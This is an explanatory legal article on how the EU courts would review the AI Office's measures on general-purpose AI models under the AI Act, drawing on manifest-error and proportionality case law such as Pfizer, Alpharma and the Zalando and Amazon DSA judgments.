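# Manifest error review in EU law and the AI Office's measures on general-purpose AI models

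## Which AI Act measures can be taken to the EU courts

In European Union law, a manifest error of assessment is an error in a complex evaluation that is plain enough for a court to annul the act without replacing the regulator's judgment with its own. EU judges look for such errors rather than redo the regulator's technical work. Where an EU institution has broad discretion, they review the burden a measure imposes in a similar way, asking only whether the measure is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. Both tests developed in older fields such as farm policy, medicines, chemicals and competition.

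The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, opens a new field for manifest error review. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Stricter rules apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). No known judgment deals with a measure of this kind, so any account of how the courts would treat one has to rely on case law from older fields. The first question is whether a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) can challenge the measure in court at all. Several of the Commission's powers over models are called "requests", and it is not obvious that a court can annul a request.

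### The action for annulment

A company that wants an EU act struck down brings an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It must establish at least one of four grounds: that the institution lacked competence, that it breached an essential procedural requirement, that it infringed the Treaties or a rule of law relating to their application, or that it misused its powers. Applicants normally plead manifest error and breach of proportionality as infringements of the law. The General Court hears the case first and rules on both fact and law. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice only on points of law, so a dispute about what a model can do would in practice end at the General Court.

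The applicant has two months from the publication or notification of the act to bring a case, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance, and the courts apply this deadline strictly. If the addressee could have challenged a decision but did not, the decision becomes final, and the addressee generally cannot contest its legality in a later case. Bringing a case does not suspend the act, so a provider that wants to keep a model on the market during the case must ask separately for interim measures.

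The addressee of a decision has standing to challenge it. Anyone else must show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. Since *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), "individually" has meant that the act affects them through attributes peculiar to them, or through circumstances that set them apart from all other persons. Competitors sometimes meet this test, mostly in state aid and merger cases where they took part in the procedure and the decision substantially affected their market position. Campaign groups almost never do. In 1998 the Court of Justice denied standing to Greenpeace, and in *Carvalho* (2021) it denied standing to families who had challenged EU climate legislation.

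The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the AI Act lets downstream providers (firms that build AI systems on someone else's model) complain to the Commission about the model's provider. A complaint might help such a firm show individual concern later, but it is of little use for challenging the Commission's inaction, because the Act does not oblige the Commission to answer with a decision. A provider can therefore sue over too much enforcement, while groups that want more enforcement can do little beyond writing letters, such as the one from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain that Uuk (2026) summarised in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

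General rules are harder to challenge. A company can challenge a non-legislative rule directly if the rule concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures, which might cover a future Commission act changing the threshold for the systemic-risk tier. Otherwise, under Article 277 TFEU, a party to a pending case may plead that a general rule behind the contested decision is unlawful, even if the deadline for challenging the rule itself has passed. If the plea succeeds, the court disapplies the rule in that case, but the rule stays in force for everyone else. The current threshold, 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, is in the AI Act itself, which was published in the Official Journal in July 2024. It is too late to bring a direct action against it, but a provider could still plead its invalidity when challenging a decision that applied it.

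### The AI Office as part of the Commission

A company that objects to something the AI Office has done sues the Commission, because the Office has no legal personality. The Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it in its directorate-general for communications networks, as Munch (2024) reported in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission the exclusive powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the tasks to the Office, which supervises models day to day. An EU agency with legal personality, such as the European Medicines Agency, defends its acts in its own name.

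The Commission remains the defendant in challenges to the AI Office's measures after the 2026 amendments. The European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confers some powers on the AI Office by name and refers to the legality of "the decision of the AI Office". But the amendments did not change Article 3(47), which defines a reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The new wording leaves open who inside the Commission may sign. The Commission's decisions belong in principle to the commissioners as a body, who can delegate, and a company facing a fine may well challenge the delegation on grounds of competence.

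### Powers over models and powers over systems

The Act sets out the powers over general-purpose models in only a few articles. The last column of the table gives the likely answer on whether a provider can bring an action for annulment, based on the wording of the Act and case law about comparable powers.

| Provision | Power | Can the provider sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 51 and 52(1)–(3) | Classification by capability, presumed above 10^25 operations; the provider must notify within two weeks and may argue for an exception | Yes, once the Commission rejects its arguments |
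| Article 52(1) and (4) | Designation by Commission decision | Yes |
| Article 91 | Requests for documents and information | Arguable |
| Article 92 | Evaluation of the model, by the Commission or independent experts | Probably, against a demand for access; probably not against the findings alone |
| Article 93(1) | Requests to comply, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Probably |
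| Article 93(3) | Decision making a provider's commitments binding | Yes, though the provider will have offered them itself |
| Article 101 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

A separate implementing regulation governs how the Commission runs evaluations and fining proceedings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the regulation.

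Articles 75 to 75d, which the Digital Omnibus amended or added, concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The AI Office has exclusive competence over a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Its competence also covers systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. For all these systems, the Office can inspect premises, make commitments binding, order corrective measures, and impose fines and periodic penalty payments. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore answers to the Office under Article 93 for the model and Article 75c for the chatbot.

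The rules on AI systems are easier for a litigant to read than the older articles on models. When the AI Office demands information about a system by decision, it must tell the company about its right to go to the EU courts. The articles on models contain no such requirement.

### Which acts have legal effects

Under *IBM v Commission* (1981), the EU courts can review an act, whatever its form, if it has binding legal effects that bring about a distinct change in the applicant's legal position. IBM lost because it challenged a statement of objections, which sets out the Commission's provisional case, instead of waiting for the final decision. By the same reasoning, a provider could not challenge the preliminary findings that must precede a fine under Article 101. Nor could it challenge the informal "technical compliance dialogues" that the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement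 powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its first tool of choice.

Fines are clearly reviewable. Under Recital 169 of the Act, the EU courts can review all Commission decisions and have unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, so they can change the amount. A designation is almost as clearly reviewable, since it moves a model into the stricter tier and brings new duties. A provider that misses the two-month deadline for challenging a designation cannot rely on getting another chance. Under Article 52 it can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the EU courts do not hear actions against a refusal that merely confirms an earlier, final decision.

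Article 51 classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as a systemic-risk model without any designation by the Commission, and the provider must notify the Commission. At that point the Commission has not adopted an act that a court could annul. The first act a court could review is the Commission's rejection of the provider's arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk.

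The wording of Article 93 causes the most trouble. Under Article 93(1), the Commission "may request" a provider to take measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. Article 93(3), on commitments, contains the words "by decision". Because Article 93(1) does not, the Commission could argue that a request is not binding. It could add that a fine for ignoring the request requires a separate decision, which the provider can challenge.

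A provider can probably challenge a request for measures under Article 93 in court, because the consequences of a request look like those of an order. Failure to comply is a ground for a fine under Article 101, separate from infringement of the Act itself. The recitals reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describe such requests as a means of making the obligations enforceable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, concedes that Article 93 does not expressly require providers to obey, but derives that duty from their general duty to cooperate under Article 53(3). A request is also more than a step towards a fine, since the European Commission can make one before it opens any fining proceedings. The courts would probably not accept that a provider told to recall a model must disobey, and risk a fine of 3% of its turnover, to get a hearing.

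### The information requests of August 2026

It is less clear whether requests for information can be challenged in court, and they are the first power the Commission has used. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. More than 30 companies received letters, mostly about safety and copyright, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described them as a step before any formal investigation.

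The term "simple request" has a settled meaning in EU competition law. A company may leave a simple request unanswered without penalty, but any answer it gives must not be incorrect or misleading. A request made by decision is binding, and the company can challenge it in the General Court. The Digital Omnibus copied this distinction into Article 75a(3) for AI systems. If the August letters were simple requests in that sense, they clearly had no binding effect and a court could not annul them, because providers were free not to answer.

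However, Article 91, which covers requests to model providers, does not distinguish between simple requests and requests by decision. Under Article 91(5) the provider "shall supply the information requested", and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a failure to comply. Every Article 91 request must also warn of fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Article 75a(3) uses the same wording for requests by decision but omits "incomplete" for simple requests. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, had said requests for information would "become mandatory" from August 2026. The law firm Orrick assumed in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that companies can challenge these requests.

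The text of the Act therefore suggests that the requests are binding, although the title on the letters suggests that they are voluntary. A court might well hold the Commission to that title, at least by refusing to let it fine a company for not replying to a request it had called simple. The question may no longer matter for the August letters, because the time limit for challenging a letter that arrived on 24 August expired on 3 November 2026.

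The Commission had not visibly moved beyond asking questions in its enforcement by late November. Uuk reported that it had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about safety incidents. The open letter to EU leaders was calling for the later steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The Commission appears not to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, or confirmed any designation. The lack of press reports about court cases is weaker evidence, because the notice of a new action appears in the Official Journal only some weeks after the applicant files it.

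### Guidelines and the code of practice

Much of what providers work from is not legally binding. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists codes of practice, guidelines and communications among the AI Office's instruments. Guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the Act and impose no duties of their own, so a direct action against them will normally fail. The Court of Justice took that view of the European Banking Authority's guidelines in *FBF v ACPR* (2021), but it examined their validity because a national court had referred the question.

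The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is harder to challenge in court. Independent experts prepared it and companies sign it voluntarily, as the Maltese data protection regulator (IDPC) noted in *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025). Signatories benefit because the Commission focuses its supervision of them on whether they keep to the code, and takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But a company that does not sign keeps the same legal duties as before and may meet them in another way.

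Until July 2026 the Commission could also have approved a code by implementing act and made it generally valid across the EU, which would have given non-signatories an act to challenge in court. The new Article 56(6) removes that power. The Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publishes the result.

A provider can realistically contest either text only later, in an action against a decision that relies on it. In that action, the provider can argue that the Commission misread the Act in its guidelines. It can also rely on the guidelines against the Commission, because since *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005) the Commission may not depart from its published guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons.

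## Manifest error of assessment: what the court checks and what it leaves alone

How closely the EU courts examine an act depends on what the applicant says is wrong with it. The courts decide questions of law for themselves. They check whether the facts are accurate, but allow the institution some latitude where establishing the facts is itself complex. If the institution has made a complex evaluation, for instance of scientific evidence about a risk, they ask only whether it made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded the limits of its discretion.

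A "manifest" error need not be obvious at a glance, and the parties may need several experts and hundreds of pages to argue about it. Under a test from *AIUFFASS v Commission* (1996), a state aid case, the applicant must produce enough evidence to make the institution's assessment implausible. Showing that a different assessment would have been equally reasonable does not help.

The standard account of the test comes from *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* and *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union*, which the Court of First Instance (called the General Court since 2009) decided on 11 September 2002. The same three judges decided both cases, which arose from a single EU ban on antibiotics in animal feed.

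### The ban on virginiamycin

Farmers had added small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed for more than thirty years because it made animals grow faster. Doctors did not use it, but they used related drugs. One of these, Synercid, looked like a possible last resort against hospital infections that no longer responded to the usual treatment. The fear was that bacteria in animals would become resistant to virginiamycin, that the resistance would pass to humans, and that the related drugs would then stop working. Both sides accepted that nobody had yet proved such a transfer for this family of antibiotics.

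Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in feed from 16 January 1998 under a safeguard clause in the EU directive on feed additives. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN) for an opinion. In July SCAN concluded that Denmark had produced no new evidence that resistance transferred to humans, and that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health there. It shared the general concern about resistance genes in farm animals, but wanted figures on how often they spread before a full risk assessment. It was confident that no harm would occur while scientists collected those figures. It noted that French hospitals had used a related drug for over twenty years, and that only about 5% of the staphylococci tested there were resistant.

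A week later Denmark told the other member states about a new study in which a resistance gene had moved between strains of bacteria in the guts of live rats. SCAN discussed the study in November and recorded, without giving reasons, that it contained no new information. The Council nevertheless called the study an important new element when it banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics throughout the EU on 17 December 1998. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, brought an action for annulment and lost.

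Pfizer's arguments called for all three kinds of review. Whether the directive obliged the Commission to consult SCAN was a question of law, which the court answered by interpreting the directive. Pfizer also complained that the preamble to the ban distorted SCAN's opinion. The court compared the two texts passage by passage and found the preamble's summary fair. It limited its review to manifest error only when it considered whether the evidence justified the conclusion that virginiamycin was a risk to human health.

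### How much evidence a precautionary measure needs

The Council relied on the precautionary principle, under which institutions may take protective measures before the reality and extent of a risk are fully established. A court therefore cannot demand conclusive proof of the risk, because the principle would have no purpose if institutions had to wait for the harm to appear.

A measure may not rest on a purely hypothetical risk. The Court of First Instance required the risk to be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available" when the institution acted. It also ruled out a policy of "zero risk". Nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm, so an institution that insisted on such proof could ban any additive.

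Between these two limits, the institution must carry out as thorough a scientific risk assessment as the circumstances allow. It must give the work to experts, whose advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency, and it must use the best available data and the most recent international research. If the data are too poor for a full assessment, it may still act, at very short notice if necessary. The court judges the assessment by what the institution knew or should have known at the time, so neither side can win with research published later.

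How much risk society should accept is a political choice, and the institutions have broad discretion in making it. They may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might be delayed. The court press office's summary of the judgments, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), calls this political part "risk management", as opposed to the scientific part.

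Much of Pfizer's case failed because it in effect challenged the political choice. The company argued that Danish hospitals were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace any that stopped working, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the court replied that the Council had to consider the whole EU, that it could try to keep as many antibiotics effective as possible, and that protecting especially vulnerable patients was a valid aim. Resistance was also virtually irreversible, which justified caution even about drugs doctors seldom used.

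### Departing from the experts

Pfizer's best point was that the Council had gone against the EU's own scientific committee, SCAN. The Court of First Instance held that the Council was free to do so because SCAN's role was advisory. The Commission answers politically to the European Parliament, whereas SCAN's members have no democratic mandate, and in the court's view their scientific legitimacy is not enough to justify the exercise of public power.

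The institution may reject the opinion's conclusion, but it must first check whether the opinion's reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant. If it then rejects the conclusion, it must explain why at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. It can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or other evidence of at least equal weight, and on any parts of the original opinion that it accepts.

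The Council mostly took this last route. SCAN had agreed that bacteria resistant to virginiamycin also resisted the related human drugs. It doubted that resistance was passing to humans but had not excluded the possibility. One Dutch farmer carried resistant bacteria with the same genetic fingerprint as those in his poultry, but SCAN objected to drawing general conclusions from a single case. In the preamble to the ban, the Council conceded this but treated the case as an indication that others might confirm. The court accepted that the institutions had drawn different conclusions from the same data and found no manifest error.

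The court was stricter about the rat study. The directive did not require the Commission to consult SCAN about new evidence, but the court held that institutions facing particularly complex science may do without the committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances, and only if something else guarantees scientific objectivity. The Council argued that SCAN had given its view in November. The court disagreed, because the Commission had never made a written request and SCAN had neither followed its own procedure nor explained its conclusion. The Council also could not rely on discussions in the Standing Committee, because that was a political body in which national governments are represented.

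The court rejected both arguments but still found the circumstances exceptional. According to Segnana, it reasoned that SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had given the institutions enough information to assess the study themselves. Pfizer therefore lost, although it was largely right about the procedure.

### *Alpharma*: acting without the committee

In *Alpharma* the institutions had even less to rely on, because SCAN had given no opinion on the product, bacitracin zinc, an antibiotic used both in feed and in human medicine. Sweden had asked the EU to ban it, but admitted in its own report that there was too little information to assess the possible risks. SCAN declined to consider the request, saying it was a matter for another committee. The Council acted without waiting for that committee's report, which was not due until the middle of 1999.

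The Court of First Instance did not accept SCAN's refusal as an excuse, because the Commission could have set the committee a deadline. Institutions cannot use organisational difficulties among their own committees to avoid their duty to make a thorough assessment. The Court again refused to treat the Standing Committee's discussions as scientific advice, partly because nobody had published the analysis.

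The court upheld the ban because the institutions had other scientific material. SCAN had examined three of the other antibiotics, and reports from the World Health Organization and several national bodies covered the problem in general. Most scientists agreed that the risk was greatest where the same or closely related antibiotics were used in both feed and human medicine. The institutions could therefore adopt a policy for that whole class of products and apply it to bacitracin zinc, unless something specific to the product contradicted it. Alpharma argued that many bacteria were naturally resistant and that the resistance could not move between them, but neither argument was strong enough to rule out applying the policy. On the first, the court admitted that the evidence did not entirely support the Council's very firm statement about the effect of bacitracin zinc, but it rejected the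 argument because scientific opinion was divided.

An institution can therefore do without an expert opinion on a particular product if it has independent scientific work on the product's class that supports treating the class as a whole. It can rely much less on *Alpharma* if it has no such work, or if its only analysis comes from its own officials and national delegates.

### Duty of care and the quality of the evidence

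The conditions in *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* build on the duty of care, which requires an institution to examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. The leading judgment on this duty is *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991). A university had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused because it believed a manufacturer in the EU made an equivalent instrument.

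The Court of Justice accepted that comparing microscopes was a technical matter on which the Commission needed discretion. But it held that procedural guarantees matter even more when an institution has such discretion, and it found several of them missing. The expert group whose view the Commission followed lacked the necessary knowledge, the university had not had a proper chance to put its case, and the Commission had not given adequate reasons. The Court declared the decision invalid without deciding whether the two microscopes were equivalent.

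*Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005) turned this concern with careful examination into a list of checks. Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines. The Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had gone beyond looking for manifest errors.

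The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. It held that the Commission's discretion in economic matters does not prevent the courts from reviewing how the Commission interprets economic data. The courts must establish whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it contains all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions drawn from it. The Court added that the quality of the evidence is especially important when a decision depends on a prediction, because the chain of cause and effect is then hard to make out. The courts have since applied these checks well outside merger control.

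An applicant who uses the *Tetra Laval* list can point to a wrong figure, a study the institution overlooked or a conclusion that goes further than the data, without having to persuade the judges that its own scientific view is better. This is usually the more promising way to plead a manifest error.

### Where review becomes substitution

*ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (C-389/21 P, 2023) shows what happens when a court goes too far. French banks must pass part of the money in certain regulated savings accounts to the Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution. Crédit lyonnais asked its supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB), for permission to exclude these sums from its leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. The ECB let the bank exclude 66% of them. It refused the rest partly because savers might withdraw large amounts before the Caisse des dépôts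 returned the money, which could force the bank to sell other assets quickly at a loss.

The General Court annulled the refusal. It found that the ECB had not properly examined the special features of these accounts, which savers regard as a safe haven, and that past banking crises involving other kinds of deposit did not show that savers would empty these accounts. The ECB appealed, and the Court of Justice held that the General Court had replaced the ECB's assessment of the risk with its own instead of checking whether that assessment was manifestly wrong. It set the judgment aside and dismissed the bank's action.

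The ECB had considered the risk of withdrawals and explained why it mattered. The General Court had presented its criticism as a failure by the ECB to examine the case carefully, which a court may review. In fact, it disagreed with the ECB about how likely such withdrawals were, and that was for the ECB to judge.

The Commission lost the titanium dioxide litigation even though it had followed its experts. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint and many other products. In 2019 the Commission classified certain powder forms of it as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. It based this on an opinion from the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee, which had relied heavily on a study in which rats developed tumours after inhaling the particles. The committee had to decide whether the dose had overloaded the rats' lungs, because the tumours would then be weaker evidence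 about the substance itself.

To calculate the load, the committee used the density of single particles. In the study, however, the particles tended to clump together. Clumps are less dense than single particles, so the same weight of material takes up more space in the lungs. In *CWS Powder Coatings and Others v Commission* (T-279/20 and others, 2022), the General Court held that the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account and that its conclusion about the overload was therefore implausible. The Commission made the same error by adopting the committee's opinion. The General Court also found that the classification did not meet the legal condition that the substance must have the intrinsic property of causing cancer.

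France and the Commission appealed (C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P), arguing among other things that the General Court had exceeded the limits of judicial review. Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside. In August 2025 the Court dismissed the appeals and upheld the annulment because the committee had left out relevant factors when it assessed the study.

The two cases are compatible, although the distinction between them is fine. A court may annul a measure because the experts never addressed something that could change their result, but not because the court would have given different weight to something they did address. A regulator is therefore safer if its file shows that it considered an objection and gave reasons for rejecting it, even if those reasons are open to dispute.

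### Too weak or too intrusive?

In both *Pfizer* and *Alpharma*, the court announced demanding rules on expert advice and then found that the institutions had met them or did not need to. It upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc even though the justification overstated the evidence. The two judgments can easily be read as evidence that this kind of review is too weak. Segnana speaks of the court's "leniency" in *Alpharma* but defends the approach as a whole. He argues that scientists can estimate a risk but should not decide whether society accepts it, and that the rules on expert advice still allow a court to stop institutions from abusing the precautionary principle.

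Review can also be too weak when an institution protects the public too little. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the precautionary principle as an inner limit on the institutions' broad discretion, so it can restrain a decision to permit a product as well as justify a ban. The EU courts have occasionally applied it this way. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-229/04, 2007), the Court of First Instance annulled the EU approval of paraquat, a weedkiller, partly because the Commission had not properly examined evidence about its effects on health.

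The opposite criticism is that a court cannot identify the "relevant factors" without making scientific judgments. In the titanium dioxide case, the judges themselves decided that the density of clumps mattered. A well-funded company can nearly always find something that a committee did not discuss. If a court could annul a measure over any such gap, the limit on review would mean little.

The usual view is that courts following *Pfizer* review the institution's reasoning but do not reassess the science. The hearing in *Alpharma* supports this. The judges questioned expert witnesses from both sides about whether findings on other antibiotics could apply to bacitracin zinc. They asked whether the institutions could reasonably have relied on those findings, not which side was right. One of Alpharma's own experts conceded that a public authority could reasonably rely on them.

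The reply is less convincing for titanium dioxide, where the General Court had to understand how particles behave in a lung before it could find that anything was missing. Some intrusion is probably unavoidable, because a court that never looked at the science could not tell a serious omission from a trivial one. The effect is limited because the institution, though it must comply with an annulment judgment, can examine the missing factor, give proper reasons and, if the evidence supports it, adopt the same measure again.

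## Manifestly inappropriate: how proportionality is tested

The principle of proportionality limits how harshly a regulator can respond to a risk, even one it has assessed correctly. In its ordinary form, the principle requires a measure to be suitable, that is, able to help achieve its aim. The measure must also be necessary, which means an institution must choose the least onerous of the suitable measures. The measure's disadvantages must also not be excessive in relation to the aim.

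A court that applied these steps in full would have to decide for itself whether a milder measure would have worked as well. The Court of Justice declined to do that in *Fedesa* (C-331/88, 1990), a case about an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. Makers and distributors of veterinary medicines argued that the ban would create a black market, that information and advice would reassure consumers just as well, and that traders would suffer heavy losses. The Court set out the ordinary steps but added that the legislature's discretion in farm policy matches its political responsibilities, so a measure in that field is unlawful only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim. The Court found that it was not obvious that allowing only natural hormones would prevent a black market, and that the ban's aims justified even substantial losses for some traders.

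Manifest error concerns the finding that a risk exists, whereas manifest inappropriateness concerns the choice of what to do about it. *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids* (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018) shows that the line between them is less clear than the courts suggest, using the EU's restrictions on insecticides that may harm bees. The Commission gave the European Food Safety Authority five to eight months, depending on the starting date used, to assess the risk. The authority had to finish before new guidance on testing was ready, and the manufacturers complained that it therefore concluded too easily that it could not exclude certain risks. The General Court treated the deadline as a matter of risk management, on which the Commission had broad discretion, even though this political choice about timing helped to determine what the scientists could find.

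### How the ban in *Pfizer* passed both tests

The Court of First Instance accepted that the Council could reasonably regard virginiamycin in animal feed as a risk to human health. Pfizer also argued that banning the additive was disproportionate, because resistance in humans came mainly from the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine. The court replied that the institutions could act against one source of resistance even if another was more important.

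Pfizer also argued that the Council could have waited for the research the EU's scientific committee had recommended. But waiting would have left the suspected risk in place, and the regulation already required the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000. As for the cost to Pfizer and farmers, the court held that public health takes precedence over economic considerations. It added that farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, even if this cost more.

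The court described cost-benefit analysis as a particular expression of proportionality in risk management. That remark did not help Pfizer, but it mattered in a later case about pesticides.

### Legislature or Commission

The reasoning in *Fedesa* depends on the legislature's political responsibilities, so it does not obviously justify equally lenient review when the Commission decides what one company must do.

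The main argument for extending the test to the Commission is that if judges are badly placed to compare ways of managing an uncertain risk, they are no better placed when the Commission made the choice. The case law largely supports this. The insecticide restrictions were a Commission regulation on three substances marketed by two companies, and the General Court still allowed the Commission broad discretion in managing the risk.

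*Commission v Alrosa* (C-441/07 P, 2010) goes further because it concerned a decision addressed to a single company. De Beers had promised the Commission to stop buying rough diamonds from Alrosa, and the Commission made the promise binding. The General Court annulled the decision as disproportionate, but the Court of Justice restored it, partly because the General Court had substituted its own view of complex economic circumstances for the Commission's.

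But De Beers had offered the commitments itself, and the Court of Justice distinguished such decisions from those in which the Commission imposes a remedy. A company that receives an order has not agreed to it, and the order burdens that company alone, without the public debate and votes that precede a general rule. The legislation may also require necessity. Article 93(1) of the AI Act, for example, allows the Commission to request measures from a model provider only "where necessary and appropriate". A provider could argue that a court must check this condition properly, like any other legal condition for using a power.

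The strictness of the test also depends on the right at stake, even when the legislature made the rule. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), the General Court applied the lenient test to Amazon's freedom to conduct a business. It was stricter about duties to disclose confidential business information, which it treated as an interference with private life. It asked whether that interference was limited to what was strictly necessary, although it accepted that the authorities may interfere more with business activities than with other parts of private life.

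The EU courts will probably review the Commission's choice of measure leniently where it depends on a contested prediction about risk. The Commission's position is weaker if the company proposed a specific, milder measure and the Commission never explained why that measure would be inadequate. A court can object to the missing explanation without choosing between the two measures.

### Measures that failed

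*Spain v Council* (C-310/04, 2006) shows that even the legislature can fail the lenient test. In 2004 the Council reformed EU support for cotton. Farmers would receive 65% of the aid whether or not they grew cotton, and the other 35% only if they grew it. Spain argued that many would stop growing it, which would defeat the reform's aim of maintaining production in regions that depended on cotton.

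The Court of Justice held that an institution with broad discretion must be able to show that it actually used that discretion, which means taking all the relevant factors into account. It must at least be able to set out the basic facts on which it relied. The Commission's study of whether cotton would remain profitable had left out certain labour costs, such as the work of farmers and their families, and the institutions had not examined the effects on local ginning businesses, which process the crop. The Court annulled the cotton scheme for breach of proportionality without deciding what the right split was, but kept the scheme in force until the Council could replace it. The replacement, adopted in 2008 after an impact assessment, had the same 65/35 split.

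On 17 May 2018, the General Court ruled on two challenges to restrictions that the Commission had placed on insecticides in 2013 to protect bees. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (T-429/13), it upheld the restrictions on three neonicotinoids, and the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021 (C-499/18 P). In *BASF Agro v Commission* (T-584/13), the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil.

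The manufacturers in both cases complained that the Commission had not assessed the impact of its measures. They relied on the Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, which called for a comparison of the likely costs and benefits of acting and not acting. The Commission could not ignore that document, because the courts hold institutions to their published guidelines, as the Court of First Instance had confirmed in *Alpharma*.

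In *Bayer* the General Court required very little of the Commission. Bozzini and Stokes report that it was enough for the Commission to have "acquainted itself with the effects, positive and negative, economic and otherwise". It did not need a formal report or precise figures, which uncertainty would often make impossible. Several member states had already suspended some uses of the insecticides, and none had reported harm to farming or the environment. One manufacturer objected that people who do not look for harm will not find it, but the court let the Commission rely on the lack of reports.

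In *BASF Agro* the Commission did not meet even that standard, because it admitted that it had made no such assessment. It argued that the legislature had already put the protection of health and the environment ahead of farm production. The General Court replied that broad discretion does not allow an institution to act without weighing the advantages and disadvantages at all. Relying on the reasoning in *Pfizer*, it treated the duty to assess the impact as an expression of proportionality. The court could therefore annul the restrictions on fipronil for the missing assessment alone, without finding them too severe.

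Requiring an institution to write down the costs and the alternatives has some value, although the difference between the two cases can look like a formality, since a few pages on costs might have saved the fipronil restrictions. The institution may notice that one of the alternatives is better, and a company can challenge what it wrote.

### The user threshold in the Digital Services Act

General rules often use a number to decide which companies have extra duties. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, imposes such duties on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Two online retailers challenged this threshold before the General Court, and both lost.

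Zalando, a fashion retailer with about 83 million users, sold its own goods alongside those of other sellers. It wanted to count only about 31 million users, in proportion to the other sellers' share of sales. The General Court let the Commission count everyone, because Zalando could not tell who had seen only its own products. Zalando also argued that user numbers are a poor way to identify dangerous platforms, as A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) records. According to the case-law digest of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court answered that marketplaces can spread illegal or dangerous goods to a large part of the population. Zalando's careful choice of sellers so far did not rule this out in future. Assessing the nature and risks of each platform would be slow and expensive, and would use resources the Commission needed for supervision. The user threshold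 was therefore not manifestly inappropriate.

Amazon accepted that it had enough users but challenged the rule itself indirectly under Article 277 TFEU. It argued that marketplaces do not cause systemic risks, and that the legislature could have used qualitative criteria or a simple presumption, as in the EU's Digital Markets Act. The General Court found no manifest error in the legislature's view that large marketplaces can cause such risks. It also held that a measure is not unlawful merely because a less restrictive one exists. This removes most of the ordinary necessity step, although the court also explained why Amazon's alternatives would have been less effective.

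Amazon's argument about costs also failed. The company said the Commission's impact assessment had underestimated them, but gave the court no estimate of what changing its computer systems would cost. The court replied that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment and is not bound by one. It added that consumer protection could in any case justify significant costs. Amazon also argued that illegal goods were more common on small marketplaces, but this did not help its case because a large marketplace could expose far more people to them.

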